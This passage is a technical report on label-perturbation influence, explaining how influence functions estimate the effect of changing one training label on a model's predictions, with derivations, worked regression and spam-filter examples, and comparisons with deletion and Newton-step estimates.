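# Label-Perturbation Influence: Estimating How a Changed Training Label Changes a Model's Predictions

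## What does it mean for one training label to affect a prediction?

Label-perturbation influence is an estimate of how much a trained model's output on a test example would change if the label on one training example had been slightly different. It belongs to data attribution, the branch of machine learning that traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. The estimate is useful to people who maintain datasets because annotators make mistakes, and a wrong label on one example can lead a model to a wrong answer on another. Computing it doesn't require retraining the model. Statisticians worked out most of the mathematics for regression models between the 1970s and the 1990s, long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

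### Training, loss and labels

Supervised learning starts from n training examples, each a pair (x_i, y_i). The input x_i might be a photograph or an email, and the label y_i is the answer the model should give for it. The model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, form a vector θ. A loss function ℓ measures how badly the model does on one example. If the loss is half the squared error and the model predicts 5 when the label is 3, the loss is ½·2² = 2. Training searches for the parameters that minimize the average loss over all n examples.

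Koh and Liang brought this kind of analysis to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They set the problem up in the same way and assumed that the average loss has second derivatives and is strictly convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Under these assumptions, the data completely determine the trained model.

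The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter. At the bottom of the bowl, the gradient of the average loss is zero because the gradients of the individual examples, which usually aren't zero themselves, cancel out. The Hessian, written H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how sharply the bowl curves. A small change in the data can shift the lowest point much farther when the bowl is nearly flat than when it curves sharply.

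Labels can be hard or soft. A hard label is a single class, such as spam or not spam, and is usually stored as 0 or 1. A soft label gives each class a probability, such as 0.8 for spam and 0.2 for not spam, perhaps because four out of five annotators chose spam. In regression, the label is a number. The difference between hard and soft labels matters because a derivative describes small changes, and a hard label can only switch from one class to another.

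### The retraining counterfactual

The retraining counterfactual is the model we get by changing the label of one training example, leaving everything else alone, and training again by the same procedure. In this report, "the effect of the label" means the difference between this model's output on the test example and the original model's output. Every estimation method in this field is meant to approximate that difference with less computation than retraining.

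The recipe leaves some choices open. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that influence has no definite value until one specifies the behaviour to measure, the change to the data, and the training process that produces the new model. They tested this on a logistic regression classifier for small pictures of clothing, a model simple enough for exact calculation. Ranking the training examples by their effect on a test picture's loss gave a quite different order from ranking them by their effect on the model's raw score for that picture, and neither ranking contained approximation error. The training process mattered as much, since an example's effect after one further gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with the inverse-Hessian estimate of its effect after full re-optimisation. The experiments reweighted and removed examples rather than relabelling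 them, but the argument applies to relabelling too. "Train again" therefore has to mean training to a new optimum, and a claim about a label's effect has to name the output it concerns.

A label's effect on a prediction can also depend on chance, because many training procedures start from random parameters and visit the examples in random order. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that even the random seed can significantly change an example's influence. Li and colleagues therefore define influence as an average over the randomness. With a strictly convex loss, every run that converges reaches the same minimum, so the problem disappears.

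### Why nobody retrains for every label

Koh and Liang used 55,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. Each image could have nine other labels, so retraining once for each possible change to a single label would take 495,000 runs, or most of a year at one minute each. MNIST is a small dataset, and this count includes only hard labels. Soft labels vary continuously, so no finite number of retrainings could cover them all.

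Measuring a training example's exact effect is even harder for neural networks. Koh and Liang checked their deletion estimates against actual retraining on a convolutional network, but they used only a tenth of the training set and a network with 2,616 parameters because repeated training required so much computation. Li and colleagues say that for large language models, even retraining a reference set of models is often infeasible, and *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) reports the same obstacle for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Hammoudeh and Lowd also point out that finding one example's exact effect on a multilayer network can be NP-complete in the worst case, which means that no efficient general algorithm is known.

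### Linear regression, where the answer is exact

Linear regression escapes all this. The model predicts xᵀb, a weighted sum of the input's features, and least squares chooses the weights b that minimise the sum of squared errors. Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y. Provided that XᵀX has an inverse, the solution is

b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

and the prediction at a test input x_t is

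x_tᵀb = Σ_j [x_tᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_j] · y_j.

The prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weight on label j, x_tᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_j, is how much the prediction changes when that label increases by one unit. The weight doesn't depend on the labels, so multiplying it by the change in label j gives the exact change in the prediction that retraining would produce, whatever the size of the label change.

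For example, we can fit a line through the origin to inputs 1, 2 and 3 with labels 1, 2 and 6, where the 6 should have been 3. XᵀX is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and Xᵀy is 1 + 4 + 18 = 23, so the slope is 23/14, or about 1.64. The prediction at input 2 is 46/14, or about 3.29, instead of the correct value of 2.

| Input | Label | Fitted value | Residual (prediction minus label) | Change in the prediction at input 2 per unit of label |
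|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.64 | 0.64 | 2/14 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.29 | 1.29 | 4/14 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.93 | −1.07 | 6/14 |

Correcting the third label from 6 to 3 lowers the prediction at input 2 by 3 × 6/14 = 18/14, from 46/14 to 28/14 = 2. Refitting the line with labels 1, 2 and 3 gives the same prediction, because the slope is then 14/14 = 1.

In the table, the label at input 3 affects the prediction at input 2 more than any other label does, including the one at input 2, because a point farther from the origin has more effect on the slope. The largest residual belongs to the label 2, which is correct. The faulty label 6 has pulled the line towards itself, which makes its own residual smaller. Someone who looked for the error by checking the worst-fitting example first would therefore check a correct label.

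Deleting the third example also brings the prediction to 2, because the other two points lie on the line of slope 1, but this match with relabelling is a coincidence. If the true label were 4, relabelling would give 34/14, about 2.43, and deletion would still give 2. The difference between the two operations is clearest when the data are clean. With labels 1, 2 and 3, the line passes through every point, so removing any one of them changes nothing, but raising the third label by one unit would still move the prediction at input 2 by 6/14. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, give a similar example with a curve, in which removing a perfectly fitted training point leaves the whole fitted curve unchanged, even though the point is close to the test point. They consider this a defect of deletion as a measure of importance, and their own method instead keeps every input fixed and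 moves the labels continuously.

### From the hat matrix to machine learning

Statisticians know these weights well. When the test input is itself one of the training inputs, the weights fill an n-by-n matrix X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, which turns the observed labels y into the fitted values ŷ. John Tukey named it the hat matrix because it puts the hat on y. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, who had learned the technique from him about ten years earlier, read its entry h_ij as the leverage of label j on fitted value i. An example's leverage on its own fitted value, h_ii, always lies between 0 and 1, and these values add up to the number of parameters p. At h_ii = 1 the model reproduces the label whatever it is, as if it had set one parameter aside for that example. In the three-point problem the leverages are 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. (Outside the training inputs the bound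 no longer applies: at input 10, the third label moves the prediction by 30/14 per unit.)

Hoaglin and Welsch's main illustration was a set of ten wooden beams, with strength as the label and specific gravity and moisture content as the inputs. Beam 4 has a leverage of 0.604, just above their rule-of-thumb threshold of 2p/n, which is 0.6 here. Its entry for beam 1 is −0.274, which shows that raising one label can lower another prediction. If the laboratory had recorded beam 4 as one unit stronger, the fitted strength of beam 1 would have dropped by about a quarter of a unit. They also distinguished leverage from actual damage. Leverage depends only on the inputs, so it shows where a wrong label would do harm, but not whether any label is wrong.

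A year earlier, *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) had combined the residual and the leverage in one number. Cook's distance measures how far the whole set of coefficients moves when one example is removed. It can be computed from the original fit, without the n + 1 regressions that the definition seems to require. For the three points, the distances are 0.02, 0.58 and 3.6. The largest belongs to the faulty label, which had only the second-largest residual. Cook found something similar in employment data for 1947 to 1962. The year with the largest residual relative to its standard error was 1956, but removing 1951 moved the estimates most.

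Deletion, however, treats an example as either sound or worthless. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, instead used small perturbations of any part of the model or data. Cook compared two examples with the same deletion measure, one with leverage 0.95 and a small residual, the other with leverage 0.01 and a large one. Under a slight change of weight, the sensitivity of the fit, expressed as a curvature, is about 0.02 for the first and 6.9 for the second. The calculation uses the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, along with mixed second derivatives taken once in the parameters and once in the perturbation. The perturbation can be a shift in the labels. Cook noted that Emerson, Hoaglin and Kempthorne had already perturbed labels in a similar way in 1984, and Lemonte (2009), in *Influence diagnostics in Birnbaum–Saunders nonlinear regression models*, later gave the calculation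 for label shifts in a family of models of material fatigue.

Cook's curvature summarises the effect on the whole fit, though, and explaining a wrong prediction requires the effect on that prediction. Wei, Hu and Fung (1998), in *Generalized Leverage and its Applications*, define generalised leverage as the derivative of each fitted value with respect to each observed label. They give an explicit expression for it in M-estimation, the broad class of methods that fit a model by optimising a sum of terms, one per example, which includes minimising an average training loss. The expression has the same ingredients as the general formula for label-perturbation influence, and for a linear model it reduces to the hat matrix. Unlike in the linear case, an example's leverage in a nonlinear model can exceed 1, so that the fitted value moves further than the label did. St. Laurent and Cook (1992) had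 already found this in *Leverage and superleverage in nonlinear regression* and called it superleverage.

Most of this work dealt with small datasets, and Koh and Liang cite a 1980 study with 24 examples and 10 parameters as typical. They made the calculations feasible for models with far more examples and parameters. They derived in full the effects of removing a training example and of changing its input, for instance by altering a few pixels of an image. For labels, they wrote only that "Analogous equations also apply for changes in y" and that the same approach can handle discrete label changes.

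## How is the effect of a label change estimated without retraining?

The label version of Koh and Liang's method, which they didn't write out, takes only a few lines of calculus to derive. It treats the switch from the old label to the new one as gradual and calculates how fast the trained parameters start to move. Multiplying that speed by the length of the whole change gives an estimate of how far the parameters would move in total. The calculation needs only the original model and its training data.

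### Moving weight from the old label to the new one

Write θ̂ for the trained parameters and R(θ) for the average training loss. Take one training example (x, y) and call its possible new label y + δ. If y is 0 for "not spam", then δ = 1 turns it into 1 for "spam". Every example has a weight of 1/n in the average. Koh and Liang, who worked with changed inputs, moved a small weight ε from the original example to the altered one, and the same construction works for labels:

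θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimises R(θ) + ε·ℓ(x, y+δ; θ) − ε·ℓ(x, y; θ).

At ε = 0, this is the original training problem. At ε = 1/n, the old label has no weight left, so θ̂(1/n) is exactly what retraining with the new label would give. Halfway between, the two labels share the example's weight equally. These intermediate problems are meaningful even if the only possible labels are "spam" and "not spam", so the method can handle hard labels.

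The gradient is zero at the minimum, so for every ε, with ∇ for the gradient in the parameters,

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε·[∇ℓ(x, y+δ; θ̂(ε)) − ∇ℓ(x, y; θ̂(ε))] = 0.

This step assumes that training has reached the exact minimum. If training stopped early, the gradient g is not zero. Koh and Liang considered a Newton step from that point, which replaces the loss with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current parameters and jumps to the quadratic's minimum. The Newton step is approximately the sum of −H⁻¹g, which is the same whichever example one changes, and the usual influence term. The influence term then estimates the difference between continuing training on the changed data and continuing on the old data, not the distance from the unfinished model to the new one.

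The next step is to differentiate the equation with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The bracket has a factor ε in front, so its own derivative drops out and leaves

H·dθ̂/dε + ∇ℓ(x, y+δ; θ̂) − ∇ℓ(x, y; θ̂) = 0.

The estimate uses the Hessian H, so the loss must have second derivatives, which some common losses lack at certain points. The hinge loss of a support vector machine, a classifier that ignores examples it gets right by a wide enough margin, has a corner where the slope jumps. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they set the derivatives at the corner to zero, the formula for deletion greatly overestimated the effects. When they rounded off the corner, for the influence calculation only, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

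Solving for dθ̂/dε requires an invertible Hessian, which at a minimum means positive curvature in every direction. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (2024) derives invertibility from strict convexity, as Koh and Liang do, but strict convexity doesn't guarantee it. For example, θ⁴ is strictly convex, but its second derivative is zero at the minimum. If a label y adds −yθ to this function, the minimum is at the cube root of y/4, which changes infinitely fast at y = 0. An L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖² added to the average loss, guarantees positive curvature for a convex loss because it adds λ to the curvature everywhere. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, therefore assume strong convexity and use L2-regularised logistic regression.

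With an invertible Hessian,

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹[∇ℓ(x, y+δ; θ̂) − ∇ℓ(x, y; θ̂)].

The same result can be derived in other ways. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) cites the implicit function theorem, which also guarantees that θ̂(ε) has a derivative. Koh and Liang's appendix and *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) instead expand the zero-gradient condition in a Taylor series and keep the leading terms. Both expansions are for a change in an example's weight, but the algebra is the same for a label change.

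What remains is to go from parameters to a prediction. Let f(x_t) be any test quantity that has a gradient in the parameters. By the chain rule, its rate of change is ∇f(x_t)ᵀ times dθ̂/dε, and the full replacement has length ε = 1/n. This gives the relabelling influence:

Δf(x_t) ≈ −(1/n)·∇f(x_t)ᵀH⁻¹[∇ℓ(x, y+δ; θ̂) − ∇ℓ(x, y; θ̂)].

The estimate assumes that the initial rate of change holds all the way to 1/n, and the resulting error for a complete flip depends on the example. Estimates for several labels can be added together, and Yang, Xu and Yu use such sums for whole sets of relabelled examples. *CHEF* (2021), a method for cleaning uncertain labels, changes an example's weight from γ/n to 1/n along with its label. The parameter change then has two parts, one from the difference of gradients and one from the extra weight (1 − γ)/n on the original example.

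### Letting the label change shrink

When labels are continuous, δ can be as small as we like. The difference between the two gradients is then approximately δ times the mixed second derivative ∇y∇θℓ. Dividing by δ and letting it go to zero gives the label-perturbation influence:

∂f(x_t)/∂y = −(1/n)·∇f(x_t)ᵀH⁻¹∇y∇θℓ(x, y; θ̂).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The mixed second derivative describes how the slope of the example's loss changes when the example's label changes. The inverse Hessian turns that change in slope into a shift in the minimum of the training loss, which is large in directions where the training loss is nearly flat. The test gradient turns that shift into a change in the test quantity.

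Unlike the relabelling influence, this formula requires a loss that is differentiable in the label, but it is exact as a derivative. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition directly in y, without introducing ε, gives H·dθ̂/dy + (1/n)·∇y∇θℓ = 0, which leads to the same result. The estimate has error only when the derivative is multiplied by a label change that isn't small.

The result is also the generalised leverage of Wei, Hu and Fung in different notation. *A log-Birnbaum-Saunders Regression Model with Asymmetric Errors* (2010) writes it as D_θ(−L̈_θθ)⁻¹L̈_θy, where D_θ is the derivative of the fitted values and L̈ contains second derivatives of the log-likelihood. Statisticians maximise the log-likelihood, which is a sum over examples, while machine learning minimises an average loss, so −L̈_θθ equals nH and L̈_θy equals −∇y∇θℓ. The two expressions therefore agree, including the factor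 1/n. Generalised leverage stays the same if the same model is described with different parameters, such as a variance instead of a standard deviation, as one would expect, since retraining would give the same predictions either way.

### Squared error, cross-entropy and softmax

For the losses that most models use, the mixed second derivative is very simple.

Squared error, ½(f − y)², has the gradient (f − y)∇f, where f is the model's prediction on the training example, and the derivative of this gradient with respect to y is −∇f. For linear regression, ∇f is the input x and H is XᵀX/n. The factors of n cancel, so the label-perturbation influence is x_tᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, the weight that least squares gives to that label in the prediction at x_t. In the three-point problem with inputs 1, 2 and 3, H is 14/3, and the influence of the third label on the prediction at input 2 is (1/3)·2·(3/14)·3 = 6/14,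 as before.

Logistic regression uses binary cross-entropy loss. The model computes a logit s, which can be any number and equals θᵀx in the linear case, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The loss −y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p) simplifies to log(1 + eˢ) − y·s. In the linear case, its gradient with respect to θ is (p − y)x, and the derivative of that gradient with respect to y is −x, which doesn't depend on the label y or the probability p.

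Softmax cross-entropy extends this to several classes. Each class k has a logit s_k and a probability p_k, and the label is a list of probabilities y_k that add up to 1. The gradient is Σ_k (p_k − y_k)∇s_k. Relabelling from class a to class b lowers y_a from 1 to 0 and raises y_b from 0 to 1, so all other terms cancel and the difference of gradients is −∇(s_b − s_a). For example, if a handwritten 4 is relabelled as a 9 and each class has its own weight vector, the difference is −x in the weights for 9, +x in the weights for 4, and zero in the weights for the other eight classes. Those classes still affect the estimate through H⁻¹, because their weights adjust when the weights for 4 and 9 change.

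| Training loss | Gradient in the parameters | Mixed second derivative | Difference of gradients for a relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (f − y)∇f | −∇f | −δ·∇f |
| Binary cross-entropy, linear logit | (p − y)x | −x | −x for 0 to 1, +x for 1 to 0 |
| Softmax cross-entropy | Σ_k (p_k − y_k)∇s_k | −∇s_k for label entry k | −∇(s_b − s_a) for a to b |

In a softmax model, adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes no probability, so without a penalty the loss is flat in those directions and H has no inverse. Koh and Liang's model for ten digits, which had 7,840 parameters, used an L2 penalty. A label's entries must add up to 1, so one entry can't change alone. A program that differentiates −Σ_k y_k·log p_k with respect to a single entry y_k will return −∇log p_k instead of −∇s_k, but the two give the same result for any change in which the entries' increases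 and decreases cancel out.

All these gradients are linear in the label, so the difference of gradients is exactly δ times the mixed second derivative, even for a large δ. The relabelling influence is therefore δ times the label-perturbation influence. An example with half its weight on label 0 and half on label 1 has the same gradient as one with the soft label 0.5, so gradually shifting the weight is equivalent to gradually changing the label.

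When the prediction or logit is linear in the parameters, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters don't contain the label. Relabelling therefore leaves the Hessian at θ̂ unchanged, and the relabelling influence on the parameters is exactly one Newton step on the new data. Wahba, Lin and colleagues derived this for penalised logistic models in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff and the Randomized GACV*. They observed that the fitted model varies continuously with the labels, even though the labels in the data are only 0 or 1. They added small random numbers to the labels and showed that a single Newton step changes the logits on the training examples by the inverse Hessian times those numbers. In linear regression the loss is quadratic, so one Newton step reaches the new minimum and the estimate is exact. In logistic regression the estimate is approximate because the curvature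 changes along the way.

Coding the labels as −1 and 1 can give a derivative with respect to the label that has the wrong sign. Koh and Liang use this coding and write the loss as log(1 + exp(−y·θᵀx)). For a flip from −1 to 1, the two gradients contain the probabilities of the two classes, which add up to 1, so the difference is again −x. *DIVINE* (2021) uses this to write the effect of a flipped label in closed form. However, the ±1 form matches cross-entropy only at the two end points, so its derivative in y can be different. For an example with logit 3 and label 1, the derivative of the ±1 form is about +0.09x, while cross-entropy gives −x/2 per unit on the ±1 scale, because moving from −1 to 1 covers two units. Converting the labels to 0 and 1 before differentiating avoids this error.

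### Logit, probability or loss

The test gradient depends on the quantity of interest. For binary logistic regression, the label-perturbation influence on the test logit is k = (1/n)·x_tᵀH⁻¹x. The influence on the probability is p_t(1 − p_t)·k, and the influence on the test loss is (p_t − y_t)·k, where p_t is the model's probability for the test example and y_t is its correct label.

We can check these by hand with a very small model. Suppose a spam filter ignores the content of emails and gives them all the same logit θ, and two of its ten training emails are labeled "spam". This is logistic regression in which every input equals 1. The trained filter gives every email a spam probability of 0.2, so H is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and k is 0.1/0.16 = 0.625. If we flip one "not spam" label to "spam" and retrain, the probability rises to 0.3.

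| Test quantity | Gradient | Original value | Estimated change | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | x_t | −1.386 | +0.625 | +0.539 |
| Probability of spam | p_t(1 − p_t)x_t | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Loss on a spam email | (p_t − y_t)x_t | 1.609 | −0.5 | −0.405 |

The estimate for the probability is exact only because this filter's probability is always the average of the labels. In general, none of the three estimates is exact for logistic regression.

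With two classes, the influences on a test example's logit, probability and loss differ only by factors that are the same for every training example. Ranking the training examples by the magnitude of any of the three therefore gives the same order, although the influence on the loss can have the opposite sign. With more classes, the gradients of these three quantities combine the class logits differently, so the rankings can differ.

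The size of the factor still matters. If a test email has a spam probability of 0.99, the factor for the probability is 0.0099, so even a label change that moves the logit considerably seems to have almost no effect when measured by the probability. Measuring the effect on the logit avoids this problem. Measuring it on the loss requires the correct answer for the test example, which someone investigating a prediction may not have. Yang, Xu and Yu chose the probability because they wanted to know when a prediction would cross the threshold between two classes.

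The test quantity can cover more than one example. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) replaced the test loss with measures of how well a model performs for one demographic group, such as the gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy. This replacement changes only ∇f in the estimate.

### Conventions that differ between papers

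These formulas differ from the published ones in a factor and a sign. Koh and Liang leave out the factor 1/n when they define the influence of a changed input on the test loss, but include it when they explain how to compute it. Omitting the factor doesn't affect the ranking of training examples, but it makes the predicted change in an output 55,000 times too large on their digit data. They also print a minus sign in front of 1/n in the step from the difference of gradients to the change in parameters, although their preceding equation implies a plus. The sign is correct again a few lines later.

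Adebayo and colleagues give the label version explicitly, with ∇y∇θℓ, and also leave out 1/n. Their formula for the test loss evaluates the test gradient at the parameters of the model retrained with the perturbed label. Taken literally, this would require the retraining that the method is meant to avoid. The derivative at δ = 0 uses the original parameters, as do their formulas for group measures. Yang, Xu and Yu's printed expression for the change in parameters is missing its minus sign, so correcting a label from 0 to 1 would appear to lower the probability of class 1 on the same input.

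Other differences are only conventions. Some authors sum the losses instead of averaging them. Their Hessian is n times larger, so its inverse already includes the factor 1/n, and applying that factor again would be a mistake. The penalty must also be n times larger, so λ/2 with an average corresponds to nλ/2 with a sum. In Koh and Liang's convention, a positive influence on the loss means that the example is harmful, because giving it more weight raises the test loss. Barshan and colleagues reverse the sign, so that positive values belong to helpful examples. The formulas in this report give the change in the test quantity itself, so a negative influence on the loss always means that the loss would fall.

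### Deletion as a special kind of relabelling

The same derivation covers deletion if the weight on the example simply drops from 1/n to zero. The deletion influence is

Δf(x_t) ≈ (1/n)·∇f(x_t)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(x, y; θ̂).

For squared error and binary cross-entropy, ∇ℓ is the residual times the gradient of the prediction or the logit, and that gradient is −∇y∇θℓ. Substituting it gives

deletion influence = residual × label-perturbation influence.

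The right-hand side is also the estimated effect of replacing the label with the model's own prediction, since this changes the label by an amount equal to the residual. To first order, then, deleting an example has the same effect as giving it the label the model already predicts, because in both cases the example no longer contributes to the gradient at θ̂. The same holds for softmax, with the list of predicted probabilities as the new label.

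In *A Generalized Approximate Cross Validation for Smoothing Splines with Non-Gaussian Data*, which predates most of this literature, Xiang and Wahba (1996) wanted to know how well a model would predict each example if it were trained on the others, without fitting it n times. They proved that removing an example gives exactly the same fit as keeping it and changing its label to the prediction of the model trained on the others. That model already minimises the loss on the rest of the data, and it also minimises the loss on the relabelled example, because the new label is its own prediction. The result holds for squared error, logistic regression and related losses, provided that the penalty doesn't depend on the labels.

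In the spam filter, deleting a "not spam" email raises the predicted probability of spam from 2/10 to 2/9, or about 0.222. Keeping the email but giving it the soft label 2/9 gives (2 + 2/9)/10, which is also 2/9. The first-order approximation uses the original prediction of 0.2 as the label and gives 0.22.

In the three-point regression, changing the label to 3, which happens to be the correct label, has the same effect as deleting the example. The first-order estimate of deletion is much less accurate. The residual at input 3 is −15/14 and the label's weight in the prediction at input 2 is 6/14, so the estimated change from deletion is about −0.46. The true change is −18/14, or about −1.29. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact formula for linear regression, which divides the residual by 1 minus the example's leverage. With a leverage of 9/14,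 this gives −3, which is the prediction without the example minus its label of 6. Relabelling influence needs no such correction in linear regression, because relabelling changes only the example's contribution to the gradient, while deletion also removes its contribution to the Hessian.

For a range of models, Nickl and colleagues also approximate the effect of deleting an example on the model's output for that example as the prediction error times what they call the prediction variance, ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇f, where H is computed from the summed loss. The prediction variance is the label-perturbation influence of an example's label on its own logit, or on its own prediction in regression. For linear regression without a penalty, it is the leverage.

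Ranking examples by the effect of deleting them gives a different order from ranking them by the effect of relabelling them, because deletion influence is the label-perturbation influence multiplied by the residual. In the spam filter, every training email has the same input, so each label has the same label-perturbation influence on the probability, 0.1. The residual is −0.8 for a "spam" email and 0.2 for the others, so the deletion influences are −0.08 and 0.02, a fourfold difference in size.

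Koh and Liang tested the deletion formula without this factor, the training example's loss term, on their classifier of 1s and 7s. They found that it overestimated the influence of many examples. This is a fair criticism for deletion, but the formula without the loss term gives the relabelling influence of a complete flip. Many of the digits whose influence looked overestimated would have had little effect if removed but a much larger effect if mislabelled.

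In a larger model, a few badly fitted examples can dominate the deletion rankings. Barshan and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and listed the five most helpful training examples for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different examples filled the 50,000 places, and the network gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. To correct this, they divided each influence by a measure of how much the example affects the model as a whole. The new lists contained about 26,430 different examples, with an average label probability of 0.928. With two classes, the division cancels the size of the residual completely, leaving the label-perturbation influence, rescaled and with a sign that depends on the label.

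Like leverage, the label-perturbation influence gives almost no information about whether a label is correct. If a dataset has two copies of the same email, one marked "spam" and the other "not spam", their labels have the same influence on every test logit, regardless of which label is wrong. The deletion influence, by contrast, is larger for the copy whose label the model disagrees with more.

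## How accurate is the estimate when a label is flipped outright?

A hard label can't change by a small amount, so an estimate for a spam label has to handle the full change from 0 to 1. Multiplying the label-perturbation influence by the label change δ relies on two approximations, and either can be inaccurate for a change this large. The first is that the example's loss gradient is linear in the label, so that the change adds δ·∇y∇θℓ to the gradient. The second is that the training loss is quadratic, so that its minimum moves by −(1/n)·H⁻¹ times the change in the gradient. Relabelling influence uses the actual difference between the gradients under the old and new labels, so it relies only on the second approximation.

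Estimating a test quantity that isn't linear in the parameters, such as a probability, introduces an additional error. Most of the examples below use the logit of a linear model, which avoids this error because it is linear in the parameters.

### When the gradient is linear in the label

For squared error, and for cross-entropy with 0/1 or one-hot labels (a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other), the gradient is linear in the label, as the derivation showed. The mixed second derivative therefore gives its exact change even for a complete flip. Apart from terms that don't contain the parameters, these losses share the form

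ℓ = A(s) − y·s,

where s is the model's score for the example and A is a function without the label in it, such as s²/2 for squared error. For softmax, y·s is a sum over the classes.

Logistic regression loses this property under the ±1 coding mentioned earlier, with the loss log(1 + exp(−ys)). Take a training example with label 1 and score s = 2. Its gradient is −0.12x. With label −1 the gradient would be +0.88x, so the flip changes it by +1.00x. The derivative at label 1 is +0.09x per unit of label, and the flip changes the label by −2, so the derivative predicts a change of −0.18x, which has the wrong sign. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian and the test gradient does not correct the sign. For a test example with the same input, the estimate would be that the flip raises the logit, although retraining would lower it.

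Values between −1 and 1 don't act as soft labels in this loss. Lowering y from 1 to 0.8 shrinks the product ys from 2 to 1.6, as if the model fitted the example less well, so the example pulls the score upwards slightly harder. At y = 0 the loss is log 2 whatever the parameters are, so the example has no effect on training. It pulls the score down only when y is below zero. A derivative taken at y = 1 describes the start of this path, where lowering y changes the gradient in the wrong direction.

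| Score of an example with label 1 | Probability of that label | Predicted change in gradient for a flip | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | +2.18x | +1.00x |
| 0 | 0.50 | +1.00x | +1.00x |
| 1 | 0.73 | +0.14x | +1.00x |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.18x | +1.00x |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.11x | +1.00x |

The estimate has the wrong sign for every example whose label the model gives a probability above about 0.78, which is most of the training set in a good classifier. Estimates for badly fitted examples are too large, so both the ranking of examples and the sizes of the estimates are inaccurate.

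Relabelling influence avoids these problems because it uses the gradient only at the two real labels, where the ±1 loss and cross-entropy agree. For hard labels there is little reason to use the derivative instead, since computing the difference requires only one more gradient.

### One Newton step, and why deletion needs a correction

In logistic regression, relabelling influence is exactly one Newton step on the new data, because the Hessian contains no labels. The Hessian is the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the training examples, plus any penalty.

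The Hessian is free of the labels only if the score s is linear in the parameters and the loss has the form A(s) − y·s. Probit regression, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal cumulative distribution function, has a loss of a different form, so its Hessian contains the labels. The Hessian of a neural network with hidden layers also contains them, because the network's score is not linear in the parameters.

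Deletion changes the Hessian even in logistic regression, because the example takes its own term p(1 − p)xxᵀ with it. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, compare the two operations for rankings of language models computed from people's votes between pairs of answers. The ranking model is a logistic regression in which each vote is a label. To turn the first-order estimate for a dropped vote into a Newton step, they divide it by 1 − h, where

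h = (1/n)·p(1 − p)·xᵀH⁻¹x.

The estimate for an added vote is divided by 1 + h to account for the curvature that the vote adds. A reversed vote needs no such correction, because reversing a vote amounts to removing it and adding the opposite one, which restores the curvature lost in the removal.

The quantity h is the logistic version of leverage. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, interpret it as the rate at which an example's fitted probability changes with its own label. They study how easily an attacker can tell that an example was in the training data, which depends on how much the model's loss on that example would rise if the model were trained without it. In both linear and logistic regression, their Newton estimate of that rise is 1/(1 − h) times the influence estimate. For linear regression, they show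 that both estimates shrink toward zero as a fraction of the true rise as h approaches 1.

In the three-point regression from earlier, the third point has a leverage of 9/14, and deleting it raises its own loss by 3.93. The influence estimate of this increase is 0.74, and the Newton estimate is 2.07. The Newton step finds the new fitted line exactly, so its remaining error comes from treating the loss as linear in the parameters.

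High leverage is common when a model has about as many parameters as training examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, fitted logistic regressions to fixed features of images, emails and sounds, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and refitted. Plain deletion influence usually underestimated the effect of removal, while the version divided by 1 − h followed the true effects closely. On a set of 1,800 dog and fish pictures with 2,048 features each, the plain estimate became accurate only under a strong penalty. They also introduced label errors, for example by adding a test picture of a car to the training set with the label "truck", and estimated how deleting the picture would change the model's logit for it. Plain influence again underestimated the effect. Someone who corrects the label instead of deleting the example can use the uncorrected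 formula, because relabelling keeps the example's contribution to the curvature.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, quantify the Newton step's advantage for logistic regression on n examples with d normally distributed features, where d is much smaller than √n. When one random example is deleted, the Newton step's error in estimating the retrained parameters grows like d/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. The influence estimate's error grows like d^1.5/n², which is larger by a factor of √d, or roughly ten for 100 features. Their theorem doesn't cover relabelling, but the influence estimate for relabelling is already the Newton step. A flip changes the gradient by x, whereas deletion changes it by the residual times x, so the error for a flip should also grow like d/n², with a larger constant.

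### Ten labels

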